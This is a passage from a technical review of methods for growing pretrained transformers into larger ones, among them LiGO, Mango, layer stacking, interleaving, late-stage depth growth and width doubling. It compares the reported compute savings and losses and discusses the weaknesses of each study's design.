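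The baseline's learning-rate schedule may also exaggerate LiGO's speedup, as it did layer stacking's. The grown BERT-Base took 215,000 steps to match the loss of a 400,000-step baseline, but a baseline scheduled to finish at 215,000 steps might have come close to the same loss.

### Conflicting results for Mango and bert2BERT

LiGO builds each type of matrix in the target only from matrices of the same type in the source, such as queries from queries. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training*, thought this wasted information, because they saw similar attention patterns across layers and across models of different sizes. Their operator, Mango, lets every target weight depend on every source weight. It replaces the full map between them with four small tensors, one each for blending matrix types, rows, columns and layers.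 The rank controls how closely these tensors can interact. At rank 1, which the team used for its main experiments, Mango has fewer learned parameters than LiGO. By the paper's formulas, growing DeiT-S into DeiT-B takes about 0.6 million parameters with Mango and 7.1 million with LiGO.

Mango saved the most compute in its designers' tests. Their results for the older methods are more surprising:

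| Target and team running the test | bert2BERT | LiGO | Mango |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B, LiGO team | 40.8% | 55.4% | not tested |
| DeiT-B, Mango team | 64.4% | 55.7% | 76.4% |
| BERT-Base, LiGO team | 29.0% | 44.7% | not tested |
| BERT-Base, Mango team | 35.6% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-Base, Mango team | 43.2% | 38.1% | 59.9% |

LiGO's learned map beat bert2BERT's fixed rules in the LiGO team's tests but lost to them on all three models in the Mango team's tests. The BERT results are not directly comparable because the two teams started from source models of different shapes. But both teams also grew DeiT-S into DeiT-B, and their results there are close for LiGO but differ by 24 percentage points for bert2BERT. bert2BERT did even worse in the LEMON team's tests than in the LiGO team's.

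Four of Mango's seven authors had also worked on bert2BERT, so they may have known how to get the best results from it. The Mango team's DeiT-B baseline was also less accurate than the LiGO team's (80.45% compared with 81.10%), which gave its grown models an easier target. The two papers disagree so much that I would not put much weight on either one's ranking.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a better-fitted map makes later training faster. They raised Mango's rank from 1 to as much as 10 while growing small image transformers. The higher-rank maps tended to give the grown network better accuracy after fitting, by 1.19 percentage points in one case, but the compute saved stayed almost the same. Longer fitting runs had produced a similar result for LiGO.

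### Preparing for many sizes at once

LiGO must be refitted for every pair of source and target shapes. Researchers at Southeast University have instead tried to prepare one set of weights for many target sizes. *Transformer as Linear Expansion of Learngene* (2024) presented an early method that could vary only the depth. *Initializing Variable-sized Vision Transformers from Learngene with Learnable Transformation* (2024), by Xia, Zu and colleagues, introduced LeTs, which can also vary the width.

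LeTs trains a compact module of 15 million parameters together with the maps that enlarge it. The team expanded the module into a full-sized image classifier and trained it for 300 passes through ImageNet, adjusting the module and the maps but never the full-sized weights directly. To start a model of another size, they selected the rows of the maps needed for that size. After one further pass, most of these models did better than models of the same size trained from scratch for 100 passes. Producing 24 models took about 800 GPU-hours in total, compared with 6,000 to train them all from scratch.

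Whether this approach saves compute depends on how many models are needed. The full-sized classifier has the shape of a model with 115 million parameters, and the from-scratch baseline for that shape trained for only 150 passes. If only that one model were needed, preparation alone would take about twice the baseline's compute.

In *Constraint-based Pre-training*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) go further and change how the source model is trained. Building on their earlier *WAVE* (2024), they make every weight matrix from tiles, each a weighted sum of a few shared templates. Pre-training adjusts both the templates and the weights in these sums, which the team calls scalers. To start a model of a new size, they freeze the templates and fit new scalers, typically a few thousand numbers, in a few hundred steps. LiGO has to learn millions of numbers because its source was trained without this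 structure. For the same reason, the new method can't be applied to a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

The WeiT method outperformed LiGO on models larger than the one used for pre-training. A classifier with 173 million parameters reached 79.4% accuracy with WeiT after 10 passes through the data, compared with 71.6% with LiGO and 30.2% from random weights. For an image generator with 922 million parameters, the error score after 100,000 steps was 37.1 with WeiT, 46.2 with LiGO and 55.5 from random weights.

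Ten passes is very little training for a classifier that starts from random weights, so the gap of 49 points mostly reflects how early the comparison stops. Feng and colleagues report that WeiT still led in full-length runs of 300 passes, but those comparisons don't count the 300 passes used to pre-train the templates. Neither LeTs nor WeiT has results on language models. Xia and colleagues list language as future work, and Feng and colleagues tested WeiT on images and simulated robot control.

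### Is it worth learning the map?

Unlike a fixed rule, a fitted map can favour the neurons and layers that matter most in a particular trained network. Copying and stacking are special cases of LiGO, so the best possible LiGO map must give a starting loss at least as low as theirs. However, the experiments with Mango's rank and LiGO's fitting time suggest that the starting loss often doesn't predict the later saving, which weakens this argument.

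A learned map needs its own starting values, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIP-Map* that the usual random ones work badly. They used a LiGO-style map in reverse, to shrink a model that matches images with text. Each entry of the Kronecker product is an entry of A times an entry of B, so if the entries of both matrices have a standard deviation of 0.05, the product's entries have a standard deviation of only 0.0025. The signal can then fade or blow up early in the fitting. Zhang and colleagues instead started from diagonal matrices that copy part of the original network, then improved them through optimization.

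Mallik and colleagues avoided learned operators for a different reason. An extra optimization stage makes it harder to tell how much of a gain comes from the starting weights. They widened their networks by direct copying, which also performed best among the width operators compared in *Stacking Your Transformers*.

Scale is a bigger objection than the need to refit for each target size, since a fit takes only 100 steps. The largest language models in the LiGO experiments had about 345 million parameters, and the team lacked the compute to go further. The maps also grow with the models. Doubling a transformer's width from 8,192 to 16,384 would require a map with 2.1 billion entries for the feed-forward neurons alone, even if every layer shared it.

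## Layer stacking and its rivals in controlled comparisons

Layer stacking repeats the trained layers in order and needs no fitted map, so a network with layers 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Interleaving instead puts each copy next to its original, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Neither operator preserves the function computed by the original network.

Stacked layers still work together to some extent because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. However, the second copy of layer 1 was trained to process raw token embeddings and now receives the output of layer 3, so the loss jumps right after growth. Interleaving changes the input to each layer less abruptly, but it separates more of the layers that were trained next to each other. *Stacking Your Transformers* defines the "connection rate" as the share of neighbouring pairs in the target that were also neighbours in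 the source. In the six-layer example, stacking keeps four of the five pairs (80%) and interleaving keeps two (40%).

### Progressive stacking of BERT

In *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking*, Gong, He and colleagues (2019) got the idea of stacking layers from BERT's attention heads. Most heads attended partly to nearby tokens and partly to the first token of the text, and many heads in layers 8, 10 and 12 looked much like those in layers 2, 4 and 6. If upper and lower layers behave similarly, the weights of trained lower layers should be good starting values for upper ones.

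The team trained a 3-layer model for 50,000 steps, stacked it to 6 layers for another 70,000 and stacked it again to 12 layers for the last 280,000. A standard 12-layer baseline trained for the same total of 400,000 steps. The stacked model reached a similar validation loss in 338 hours instead of 441, which is 23% less, including the time spent training the shallower models. Most of the saving came from the fact that shallower models take less time per step. If a step's duration is proportional to depth, using fewer layers for the first 120,000 steps saves 18%. The stacked model also averaged 78.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 77.4 for the baseline.

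Gong and colleagues compared stacking with a function-preserving alternative, which put new layers on top of the trained ones and set the new layers' final matrices to zero. It converged slowly and saved no time, with or without added noise. The rest of each new layer was random, so the alternative differed from stacking both in preserving the function and in having new layers that contained nothing learned. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the result.

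The team also varied when they grew the model. Stacking helped only before a certain training step, which came later for deeper models. After that step, the shallow model was learning too little to justify training it further.

### Four operators in two directions

Five years later, most growth experiments still used BERT, and different teams used different training settings. The team behind *Stacking Your Transformers* therefore reduced the published methods to four operators and tested each in depth and in width, on language models similar to Meta's Llama:

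- Copying stacks the layers in depth. In width, it splits neurons into copies with unequal outgoing weights.
- The learned operator is the team's own implementation of LiGO.
- The zero operator adds depth by copying trained layers and setting their final matrices to zero, so that they contribute nothing at first. In width, it gives new neurons random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights.
- The random operator adds random weights behind a mask, which training gradually removes.

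Each source model had about 400 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. The team grew it to 1.1 billion parameters, about a fourfold increase excluding the embedding tables, and trained it on another 97.5 billion tokens. They counted the source's training as equivalent to training the target on 2.5 billion tokens, so each grown model used the same total compute as a baseline trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

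The table shows the speedup in reaching the same training loss, the equivalent saving in compute, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. A negative speedup means that growth used more compute than training from scratch.

| Operator | Speedup | Saving | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, copying (stacking) | 49.1% | 33% | 16.73 |
| Depth, learned | 48.6% | 33% | 16.93 |
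| Depth, zero | 46.6% | 32% | 17.35 |
| Depth, random | −25.7% | −35% | 17.85 |
| Width, copying | −0.7% | −1% | 18.03 |
| Width, random | −13.8% | −16% | 18.29 |
| Width, learned | −15.4% | −18% | 18.44 |
| Width, zero | −17.9% | −22% | 18.76 |
| Training from scratch | 0% | 0% | 17.98 |

Stacking came first, but the top three operators are within 2.5 percentage points of one another, and the team didn't have the resources to repeat runs and measure the noise. The evidence that depth growth beat width growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence that stacking beat the other two depth operators. The top three all put trained weights into the new layers, and the random operator, which didn't, did far worse.

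The width results conflict with the large savings that other teams reported for LEMON and HyperCloning. Those teams left out the source model's training, but here that training is only 2.5% of the total, so this omission can't explain much of the difference. Differences in implementation may explain more. According to the appendix, the width-copying operator can't exactly preserve the function through RMSNorm, the normalization these models use. The random operator follows a method designed to grow a network in many small steps, but the team used a single step. The table therefore compares simple one-step versions, and some of the original methods might have done better.

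### Larger models and longer runs

The team then tested stacking alone on larger models and longer runs, with the same growth factor and amount of source training. These runs include the 7-billion-parameter model that needed 194 billion tokens to match a baseline trained on 300 billion.

The last column below expresses each speedup as a head start, which is the number of baseline tokens that stacking saved after subtracting the source model's training. The rows are ordered from fewest to most tokens per parameter.

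| Target | Baseline tokens | Tokens per parameter | Speedup | Saving | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 160B | 23 | 40.8% | 29% | 46B |
| 7B | 300B | 43 | 54.6% | 35% | 106B |
| 3B | 240B | 80 | 54.5% | 35% | 85B |
| 1.1B | 100B | 91 | 49.1% | 33% | 33B |
| 410M | 400B | 980 | 53.1% | 35% | 139B |
| 410M | 700B | 1,700 | 31.0% | 24% | 166B |

The 7-billion-parameter model's head start more than doubled while the baseline's token count nearly doubled, so the percentage saved did not shrink. But for the 410-million-parameter model, which trained on 750 billion tokens, the head start grew by only 19% as the baseline's token count grew by 75%, from 400 to 700 billion. So for a heavily overtrained model, the head start from stacking begins to look fixed.

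The team drew a more optimistic conclusion. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the gap in loss between the two 410-million-parameter models and found that the gap would still be positive after 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times the length of the actual run. The gap could stay positive even if the percentage shrank. They also fitted a line relating compute to loss across their four model sizes. It suggested that stacking would also save compute for models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, but they called this an initial estimate.

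Stacking also improved results after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A stacked 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on 290 billion tokens averaged 57.3 on seven tests, while the baseline averaged 55.8 after pretraining on 400 billion tokens. Stacking sped up training by about 60% for Samba, a model that alternates attention with another kind of layer, so the benefit isn't limited to standard transformers.

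All the large runs have the unfinished learning-rate schedules described earlier, so every speedup in the table compares models that stopped early.

### How long to train the source and how far to grow it

To find the best time to grow a model, the team stacked sources trained on 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 billion tokens into targets of 410 million, 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and compared the results at equal total compute. Stacking untrained layers did no better than ordinary random weights, so the repeated structure alone doesn't help. A source trained on just 1 billion tokens gave a clear speedup. Beyond some point, training the source further used compute that would have helped more in training the target.

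The team fitted a formula for the best number of source tokens, d, given the target's parameters N and the total compute C:

log₁₀ d = 0.88 × log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74.

For a 70-billion-parameter target trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 42 billion tokens for the source. With a growth factor of 4, the source has 17.5 billion parameters, so it is trained on 2.4 tokens per parameter, which takes about 0.5% of the main run's compute. The recommended source training becomes shorter as the budget rises. An 8-billion-parameter target trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6.6 billion source tokens, fewer than the 11.1 billion recommended for a 7-billion-parameter target trained on 2 trillion. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest target in the timing experiments had 3 billion parameters.

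This advice suits a laboratory that trains a small, disposable network at the start of a large run. It doesn't apply directly to growing a finished model, because the formula counts the source network's training as part of the budget.

The team tested growth factors from 2 to 24 on a 24-layer target and from 4 to 32 on a 32-layer one. Factors between 2 and 4 worked best. A 2-layer source stacked 16 times still did much better than training from scratch, but a 1-layer source did worse. The team had too little data for a reliable formula and recommended a factor of 4. Later scaling-law studies fitted limits on how far growth remains beneficial.

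### The order of the copies

The four-operator comparison doesn't show whether stacking is the best way to arrange copied layers. In a separate test, the team grew an 8-layer source model to 24 layers by stacking or interleaving the copies. The two models did equally well at first, but the interleaved one fell behind as training continued. The team attributes this to the connection rate, which was 91% for stacking and 30% for interleaving.

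Repeating only some of the layers gave mixed results. With a 6-layer source and a 24-layer target, repeating layers 3 to 5 seven times worked about as well as stacking the whole network, but repeating layers 1 to 3 seven times did worse than training from scratch. Both arrangements have a connection rate of 74%, so the choice of layers must also matter. The first layers do specialized work on the raw embeddings and may work poorly in the middle of a network.

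Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, found that whether stacking or interleaving works better depends on how long the source model has trained. They doubled the depth of a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, of which 700 million are active for each token, using checkpoints from many stages of its training. For checkpoints trained on up to roughly 20 tokens per active parameter, the compute-optimal amount, the two methods performed about equally well. For later checkpoints, interleaving gave a lower loss and better accuracy. Interleaving also did better with a 17-billion-parameter source trained with about 13 times the compute-optimal amount of compute.

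They explain this by the size of the weights. Early in training, the typical weight is about the same size in every layer. As training continues, later layers come to have larger weights than earlier ones. Stacking then puts the small weights of layer 1 right after the large weights of the last layer. In their fully trained 3-billion-parameter model, the drop at this point was about ten times the average difference between neighbouring layers. Interleaving keeps the gradual increase.

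The two studies are only loosely consistent. The 8-layer source in *Stacking Your Transformers* had trained on roughly 20 to 30 tokens per parameter, depending on whether the count includes the embedding tables. That is close to the threshold or slightly past it, where Wang, Ding and colleagues would predict a tie or a small advantage for interleaving. One study also used a dense model and the other a mixture of experts. The direct evidence favours interleaving for sources trained far past the threshold, as most finished models are.

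A network can be grown in one step or several. *Stacking Your Transformers* compares a single jump from 6 to 24 layers with progressive growth through 12. With 10 billion tokens of training before each doubling, the single jump gave 2.4 points higher average accuracy after 100 billion tokens. Progressive growth has since improved. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) introduced MIDAS, which adds a few layers at a time. Earlier gradual methods repeatedly copied the last block of layers to the top, even though the last layers have a special role. The copied layers also stayed very similar until the end of training, much as in a looped model, which runs the same layers several times. MIDAS copies the middle block instead, which leaves the first and last layers in place.

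### Why an operator that disrupts the function can win

Stacking raises the loss at the moment of growth, yet it performed best in the eight-way comparison. To test whether preserving the function was hurting other operators, the team added noise to the width-copying operator, mixing 80% of each copied weight with 20% of a random one. After 40 billion tokens, the noisy version had a perplexity 0.27 lower and an average accuracy 0.41 points higher than the noiseless one. The same amount of noise also slightly improved stacking, but larger amounts made it much worse. The gains are small enough that they need to be confirmed with repeated runs. Noise also breaks the symmetry between copied neurons, which would help a width operator whether or not the function changed.

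Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape-Aware Growing*, tested more directly whether a low starting loss predicts good final performance. They trained a 12-layer BERT for 500,000 steps and grew it to 16 layers in 30 ways, combining five positions for the new layers, three block sizes (from interleaving to copying four layers together), and either copied or random weights. They then trained each grown model for another 100,000 steps on the same data in the same order.

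Across the 30 operators, the correlation between the loss just after growth and the final loss was −0.51, so operators that disrupted the model more tended to end with a lower loss. The correlation between the loss after 5,000 steps of training and the final loss was 0.98. Karp and colleagues suggest that a grown model first adapts rapidly to its new layers and then improves at a slower, more predictable rate. The ranking of operators by loss becomes informative only after the rapid phase, which lasted about 50 steps for BERT.

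Based on this, their selection rule is to train every candidate briefly and then continue with the one that has the lowest loss. The table compares final validation losses under different rules for BERT and for a 1.1-billion-parameter language model that they also grew from 12 to 16 layers.

| How the operator was chosen | BERT | 1.1B language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 30 in hindsight | 1.7461 | 2.1254 |
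| Lowest loss after a short trial | 1.7461 | 2.1268 |
| Copy the last four layers to the top | 1.7747 | 2.1357 |
| Lowest loss just after growth | 1.7875 | 2.1398 |

The BERT trials lasted 200 steps each, so testing all 30 candidates took 6,000 steps, or 6% of the training that followed. The language model needed trials of 2,000 steps, and 30 of those equal 60% of its subsequent training. A laboratory would have to shorten the list of candidates first or reuse a choice made on a smaller model.

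The negative correlation is weaker evidence against function preservation than it seems. In both experiments, the operator with the lowest starting loss put random layers on top, where their small weights had little effect on the output. As in Gong's experiment, the operator that changed the function least also put no trained weights into the new layers. None of the 30 operators preserved the function exactly while filling the new layers with trained weights.

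The zero operator for depth in the eight-way comparison does that, because it sets only the final matrices of its copied layers to zero. Its speedup was 46.6%, compared with 49.1% for stacking. Together, these experiments are good evidence that an operator doesn't have to preserve the function and that the starting loss is a poor guide for choosing one. They don't show that preserving the function does harm, but the contents of the new layers seem to matter more than whether the function is preserved.

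### Stacking under a fixed time budget

Kaddour and colleagues ran the most sceptical test of stacking before most of these results appeared. Their comparison used fixed time budgets with matching learning-rate schedules, and it tested progressive stacking on a 16-layer version of BERT with 120 million parameters and on T5-Base, a Google model that turns one text into another. They kept the original proportions, doubling the depth after 12.5% and 30% of the training time, and then ran further tests on each pretrained model with three random seeds. The table shows the average scores, where higher is better. SuperGLUE is a harder set of language-understanding tests than GLUE, and the T5 test measures how well the model follows written task instructions.

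| Test | Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE | Baseline | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| | Stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| BERT, SuperGLUE | Baseline | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| | Stacking | 58.6 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| T5, instructions | Baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| | Stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |

On T5, stacking scored higher with 6 hours of training than the baseline did with 12, but the baseline had overtaken it with 24. Kaddour and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested improved the final scores at 24 hours. This may slightly understate stacking's benefit on GLUE, where its average was 1.1 points higher than the baseline's, but the baseline's scores varied by about as much between seeds.

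Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to much longer runs. *Stacking Your Transformers* cited this debate as a reason for training its 410-million-parameter model on 750 billion tokens. The speedup was still 31% at 700 billion tokens, strong evidence that stacking's advantage doesn't vanish early in training. The paper also increased depth in a single jump, which had worked better than the progressive version that Kaddour and colleagues tested. But the unfinished learning-rate schedules leave the other half of the criticism unanswered. A baseline whose learning rate had finished falling at 194 billion tokens might have come closer to the stacked 7-billion-parameter model than the published curves suggest.

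Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, finished their training schedules. They trained 360-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and 1.7-billion-parameter models on 400 billion, adding four layers at a time in the middle. They grew some models with MIDAS and others with LIDAS, their own variant, which centres the copied block on the middle layer. Every model reached full depth before the learning rate began its final decay, and the baselines had the same schedule and number of steps.

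The grown models trained 29% faster, which is a saving of 22%. As with Gong's BERT, the saving came from running fewer layers early on, and multiplying layers by steps for the larger model gives almost the same figure. The final losses were close:

| Model | Baseline loss | MIDAS loss | LIDAS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| 1.7B | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |

This is better evidence than a comparison between unfinished runs, but it still isn't the test that Kaddour and colleagues proposed, because the baseline used more compute. That test would need a baseline trained for 22% fewer steps, with a schedule set to that length. The loss falls very slowly at 400 billion tokens, and the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted implies that using 22% fewer tokens would raise the 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss by only about 0.02. A difference of 0.01 between MIDAS and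 the baseline could therefore cancel about half of the compute saving, so losses rounded to two decimals are too imprecise to show how much MIDAS saves. The evidence for LIDAS is stronger, since it matched or beat the baseline at both sizes.

The grown models had a clearer advantage in reasoning. At 1.7 billion parameters, the baseline solved 13.8% of a set of math word problems, MIDAS 16.1%, and LIDAS 18.6%. Kapl and colleagues link this to how the models use their depth. On a simple test of tracking variables, the baseline had almost reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. However, further training on mathematical web pages narrowed the gap on word problems to about one percentage point.

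## Growing late in training

The experiments in *Stacking Your Transformers* grew their models early, so nearly all the compute went into the full-sized model, and the saving depended on how fast that model learned. Growing later saves compute more directly, because each training step on a small model is cheap. If a run spends a fraction f of its steps on a model with a fraction r of the target's parameters, its cost relative to training the target throughout is

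f × r + (1 − f).

Training a model at half the target size and growing it to full size at the midpoint uses 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 75% of the baseline compute. Starting at 2% of the target size and growing after 80% of the steps uses 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 = 21.6%, a saving of 78%. The saving is real only if the grown model can catch up in the remaining steps with a model that was large from the start.

### From no layers to sixty

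Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, starts from a zero-layer transformer. It has only an embedding table and an output layer, so it predicts the next token from the current token and its position alone. Bu trained this model for 80% of a run, then added all the layers at once with random weights and trained the result for the remaining 20%. The largest model grew from 150 million parameters to 7 billion parameters and 60 layers. Its final validation loss was within 0.2% of the loss of a model that had 60 layers throughout. For a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, the difference was within 0.5%. Bu reports a speedup of about five times for both sizes.

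For the smaller model, this figure overstates the saving. Its zero-layer source has 39 million parameters, or 31% of the target's, because the embedding table makes up a large part of a small model. Training therefore takes 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 = 45% of the baseline's compute, a saving of 55%. By the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a 0.5% gap in loss after a run of this length (about 315 billion tokens) means that the baseline could match the grown model's loss with up to 18% fewer tokens, which could reduce the saving to about 45%.

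The saving for the 7-billion-parameter model remains after both corrections, but that model had little training. If it ran for the same 600,000 steps, its smaller batches add up to about 39 billion tokens, fewer than 6 per parameter. Better evidence comes from models with 0.25 to 2 billion parameters, trained on 50 tokens per parameter. Growing these models 80% of the way through training made them 3 to 5 times more compute-efficient, as it did for a set of mixture-of-experts models trained on 100 tokens per parameter. The advantage increased with model size.

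Bu also trained a model from scratch for only the 120,000 steps that the grown model had spent at full size, with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Most growth papers leave out this comparison. The from-scratch model ended with a clearly higher loss than the grown model, which shows that the training before growth still helped, even though the loss jumps sharply when the new layers are added.

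### Conditions for catching up

The learning-rate schedule matters most. Bu recommends warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. With this schedule, a 12-layer model could catch up after growing at almost any point in the first 80% of the run, whereas with a cosine schedule it failed to if it grew after about the halfway point.

During the constant phase, catch-up time hardly depended on when growth happened. Growing at 10% and at 60% of the run both required about 30,000 further steps, or 16 billion tokens. Making the batches four times larger after growth reduced the number of steps needed but not the number of tokens. Catch-up time was also similar for target models of 124 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters.

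If catching up always takes 16 billion tokens, the percentage saved by late growth rises with the length of the run, unlike the percentage saved by a fixed head start. Suppose the learning rate decays over the last 10% of the run and the model has to catch up before the decay starts. The model can then stay small for 85% of a 315-billion-token run, but for only 50% of a 40-billion-token run. A compute-optimal run for the 124-million-parameter model is just 2.5 billion tokens long, so it would finish long before the model caught up. The 16-billion-token figure may not apply everywhere, though, since the 7-billion-parameter model seems to have had only about 8 billion tokens after growth.

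The source's size mattered less than expected. In 150 runs, Bu grew models with 0, 1, 2, 6 or 18 layers to 12, 24 or 36 layers at ten different times. A deeper source took more compute but did not allow later growth, and growing in several stages was no better than growing once. This seems to conflict with *Stacking Your Transformers*, where one-layer sources did worse than training from scratch and growth factors between 2 and 4 worked best. But in that paper the source had to make the target learn faster, and a deeper source can transfer more, while in Bu's runs the target only had to catch up.

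The new layers can hold random weights or copies of a trained layer. Copied layers with only their last matrix set to zero preserved the network's function, which avoided the jump in loss, and they learned as fast as ordinary copies. Random layers worked best when placed after the trained ones, on the output side.

Bu also kept the same learning rate before and after growth. This relies on μP (maximal update parametrization), a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates so that the best settings for a small model stay close to the best for a large one. A variant of Muon reached lower losses than AdamW at every level of compute.

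### What the theory explains

Bu's theory treats the loss as convex, like a bowl with a single lowest value. A real network's loss isn't convex, although the resulting formulas often track real training curves well. The theory gives an upper bound on the final loss of the grown model and another for a model trained at full size throughout. The difference between the two bounds is

S × [L(w\*) − L(W\*)] + (‖x_τ − x\*‖² − ‖x₀ − x\*‖²) / (2 Σηₜ).

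L(w\*) and L(W\*) are the lowest losses that the small and large models can reach. Σηₜ is the learning rate summed over all steps of the run, and S is the share of that sum that comes before growth. In the last term, x_τ is the new layers' starting weights, x₀ is the random weights they would have had in the baseline, and x\* is their best values. This term is zero on average if the new layers start from random weights, but it is negative, which helps, if copied weights start closer to the best values.

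The schedule matters because of the first term. If the model is grown at 80% of the run, S is about 99% with a cosine schedule that decays to zero, so almost no learning rate is left for the large model. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule that decays over the last 10% of the run, S is about 84%.

However, the proof doesn't establish that the grown model catches up. It subtracts one upper bound on loss from another, which doesn't limit the difference between the actual losses. It also assumes that the best large model contains the best small model unchanged. Even with the better schedule, the formula allows a gap of 84% of the difference between the best zero-layer model and the best 60-layer one, far more than the measured gap of under 0.2%. The theory correctly predicts which schedule works better, but nobody has explained why the grown model catches up almost completely in experiments.

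### Doubling the width halfway through

All of Bu's experiments add depth. Adding width late in training is harder, and the most detailed tests of it are in SPARKLING, by Yu and colleagues on a ByteDance-led team. They doubled the width of their mixture-of-experts model in three ways, each time halfway through a run of 200 billion tokens. The baselines were trained at the larger size from the start. Without growth, the model ended with a loss of 2.3673 after training on the same amount of data.

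| Width doubled | Compute saved | Time saved | Grown model's loss | From-scratch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the experts | 20% | 21% | 2.3153 | 2.3096 |
| Between layers | 25% | 22% | 2.2933 | 2.2795 |
| Both | 35% | 33% | 2.2415 | 2.2225 |

The experiment's main finding is that the grown models ended only slightly behind the baselines. The compute savings follow from the model sizes alone, regardless of how well growth works. For example, doubling both widths raises the active parameters from 450 million to 1.5 billion, so training on half the tokens at the smaller size saves 35% of the compute.

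Estimating the saving at equal loss requires a baseline trained with less compute. Yu and colleagues report that a model trained from scratch with the same compute as the model grown inside its experts has a loss 0.0163 higher. Interpolating between this shorter baseline and the full one suggests that growth saves about 15% of the compute at equal loss, rather than 20%. The 35% figure needs a similar correction. The baselines may also have had worse learning rates. Their peak rates came from a published formula, while the grown models kept the small model's higher rate because it had worked better in trials.

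On average, the grown models did better than the baselines on 12 downstream tests, despite their higher losses. With both widths doubled, the grown models averaged 62.6%, compared with 60.9% for the baselines. But more than half of this difference comes from a single arithmetic test, where scores varied widely between versions of the method, so it is weak evidence that growth improves a model's abilities.

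### Activation scale, optimizer state and learning rate

Yu and colleagues changed three things at the moment of growth and tested their effects separately.

The first is the scale of the activations, measured by their root mean square. The rest of the network was trained with each layer adding an output of a certain size to the residual stream. If growth makes a layer's output much larger, it outweighs what the other layers add, and if much smaller, the layer has little effect. Summing twice as many independent inputs makes the typical output √2 times larger, so the operator divides the weights by √2. If the new inputs are exact copies of the old ones, the output doubles, so the weights need to be divided by 2, as in Net2Net.

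The optimizer state also affects whether duplicated neurons stay identical. AdamW sets the size of each step by dividing the running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of the running average of their squares. Duplicated neurons stay identical if both averages are copied along with the weights, or if both are reset to zero for every weight. Yu and colleagues keep the averages for the original weights and reset them only for the copies, so the two receive different updates.

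For example, suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so both averages are 1 and the step is 1 times the learning rate. With the team's settings, a new gradient counts for 10% of the first average and 5% of the second. If the copy's averages are reset to zero, the next gradient of 1 brings them to 0.1 and 0.05, and the copy's step is 0.1/√0.05 ≈ 0.45 times the learning rate (assuming the optimizer's step counter carries on from before). The two neurons differ after one step, even though their gradients were the same. In the tests, resetting only the copy's averages led to faster recovery and a lower loss than either copying or resetting everything. Rescaling the stored averages to match the rescaled weights made no difference.

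The third change is to the learning rate. The original weights keep their existing schedule. The rate for the new weights rises to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps and then falls again.

The table compares this combination with other methods for doubling the width inside the experts.

| Method | Final loss |
|---|---|
| No growth | 2.3673 |
| Uneven copies, learning rate decays 50% faster | 2.3516 |
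| Rescaled optimizer state, schedule moved to match the current loss | 2.3426 |
| Exact copies with rescaled weights | 2.3276 |
| Copies with equal and opposite noise | 2.3256 |
| Higher learning rate for all weights, old and new | 2.3193 |
| Uneven copies (1:2 split) | 2.3180 |
| Full SPARKLING method | 2.3153 |
| Training from scratch | 2.3096 |

Faster decay did poorly, although LEMON recommends lowering the learning rate sooner than usual. That recommendation was meant to finish training in fewer steps, whereas every model here trains on the same number of tokens, so decaying early wastes some of them.

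Most of SPARKLING's benefit comes from breaking the symmetry with an optimizer reset and a learning-rate boost. Compared with starting from exact copies without any correction, these two changes together lower the final loss by 0.015, rescaling the weights alone lowers it by 0.004, and all three lower it by 0.017. But the full method may only be fixing a problem that exact copies create. Starting the new neurons' incoming weights at zero, with none of the three changes, gave a loss of 2.3165, only 0.0012 higher than the full method's. Repeated runs could reverse a difference that small.

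### Widening without disturbing training

*μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a widened network can compute exactly the same function as its source, both when it is widened and at every later training step.

Suppose that growth copies every hidden neuron once and halves the weights between the doubled layers to preserve the outputs. Each of these weights then has half the original's gradient, so plain gradient descent moves it half as far and keeps it at exactly half the original's value. Adam cancels out the size of the gradient and would move the weight the full distance, so its learning rate for these weights must be halved. Its stored average of gradients must also be halved, and its average of squared gradients must be quartered. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in proportion to the learning rate, so its weight decay setting must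 double to offset the halved learning rate. μP makes the same changes to the settings automatically.

The proof covers most standard architectures and optimizers that treat each weight separately, such as Adam, but not Muon. The resulting network never does better than the small one, so it is useful only as a baseline. If a search over noise levels includes zero, one of the candidates is continued training of the small network, and the noisier candidates have to beat it.

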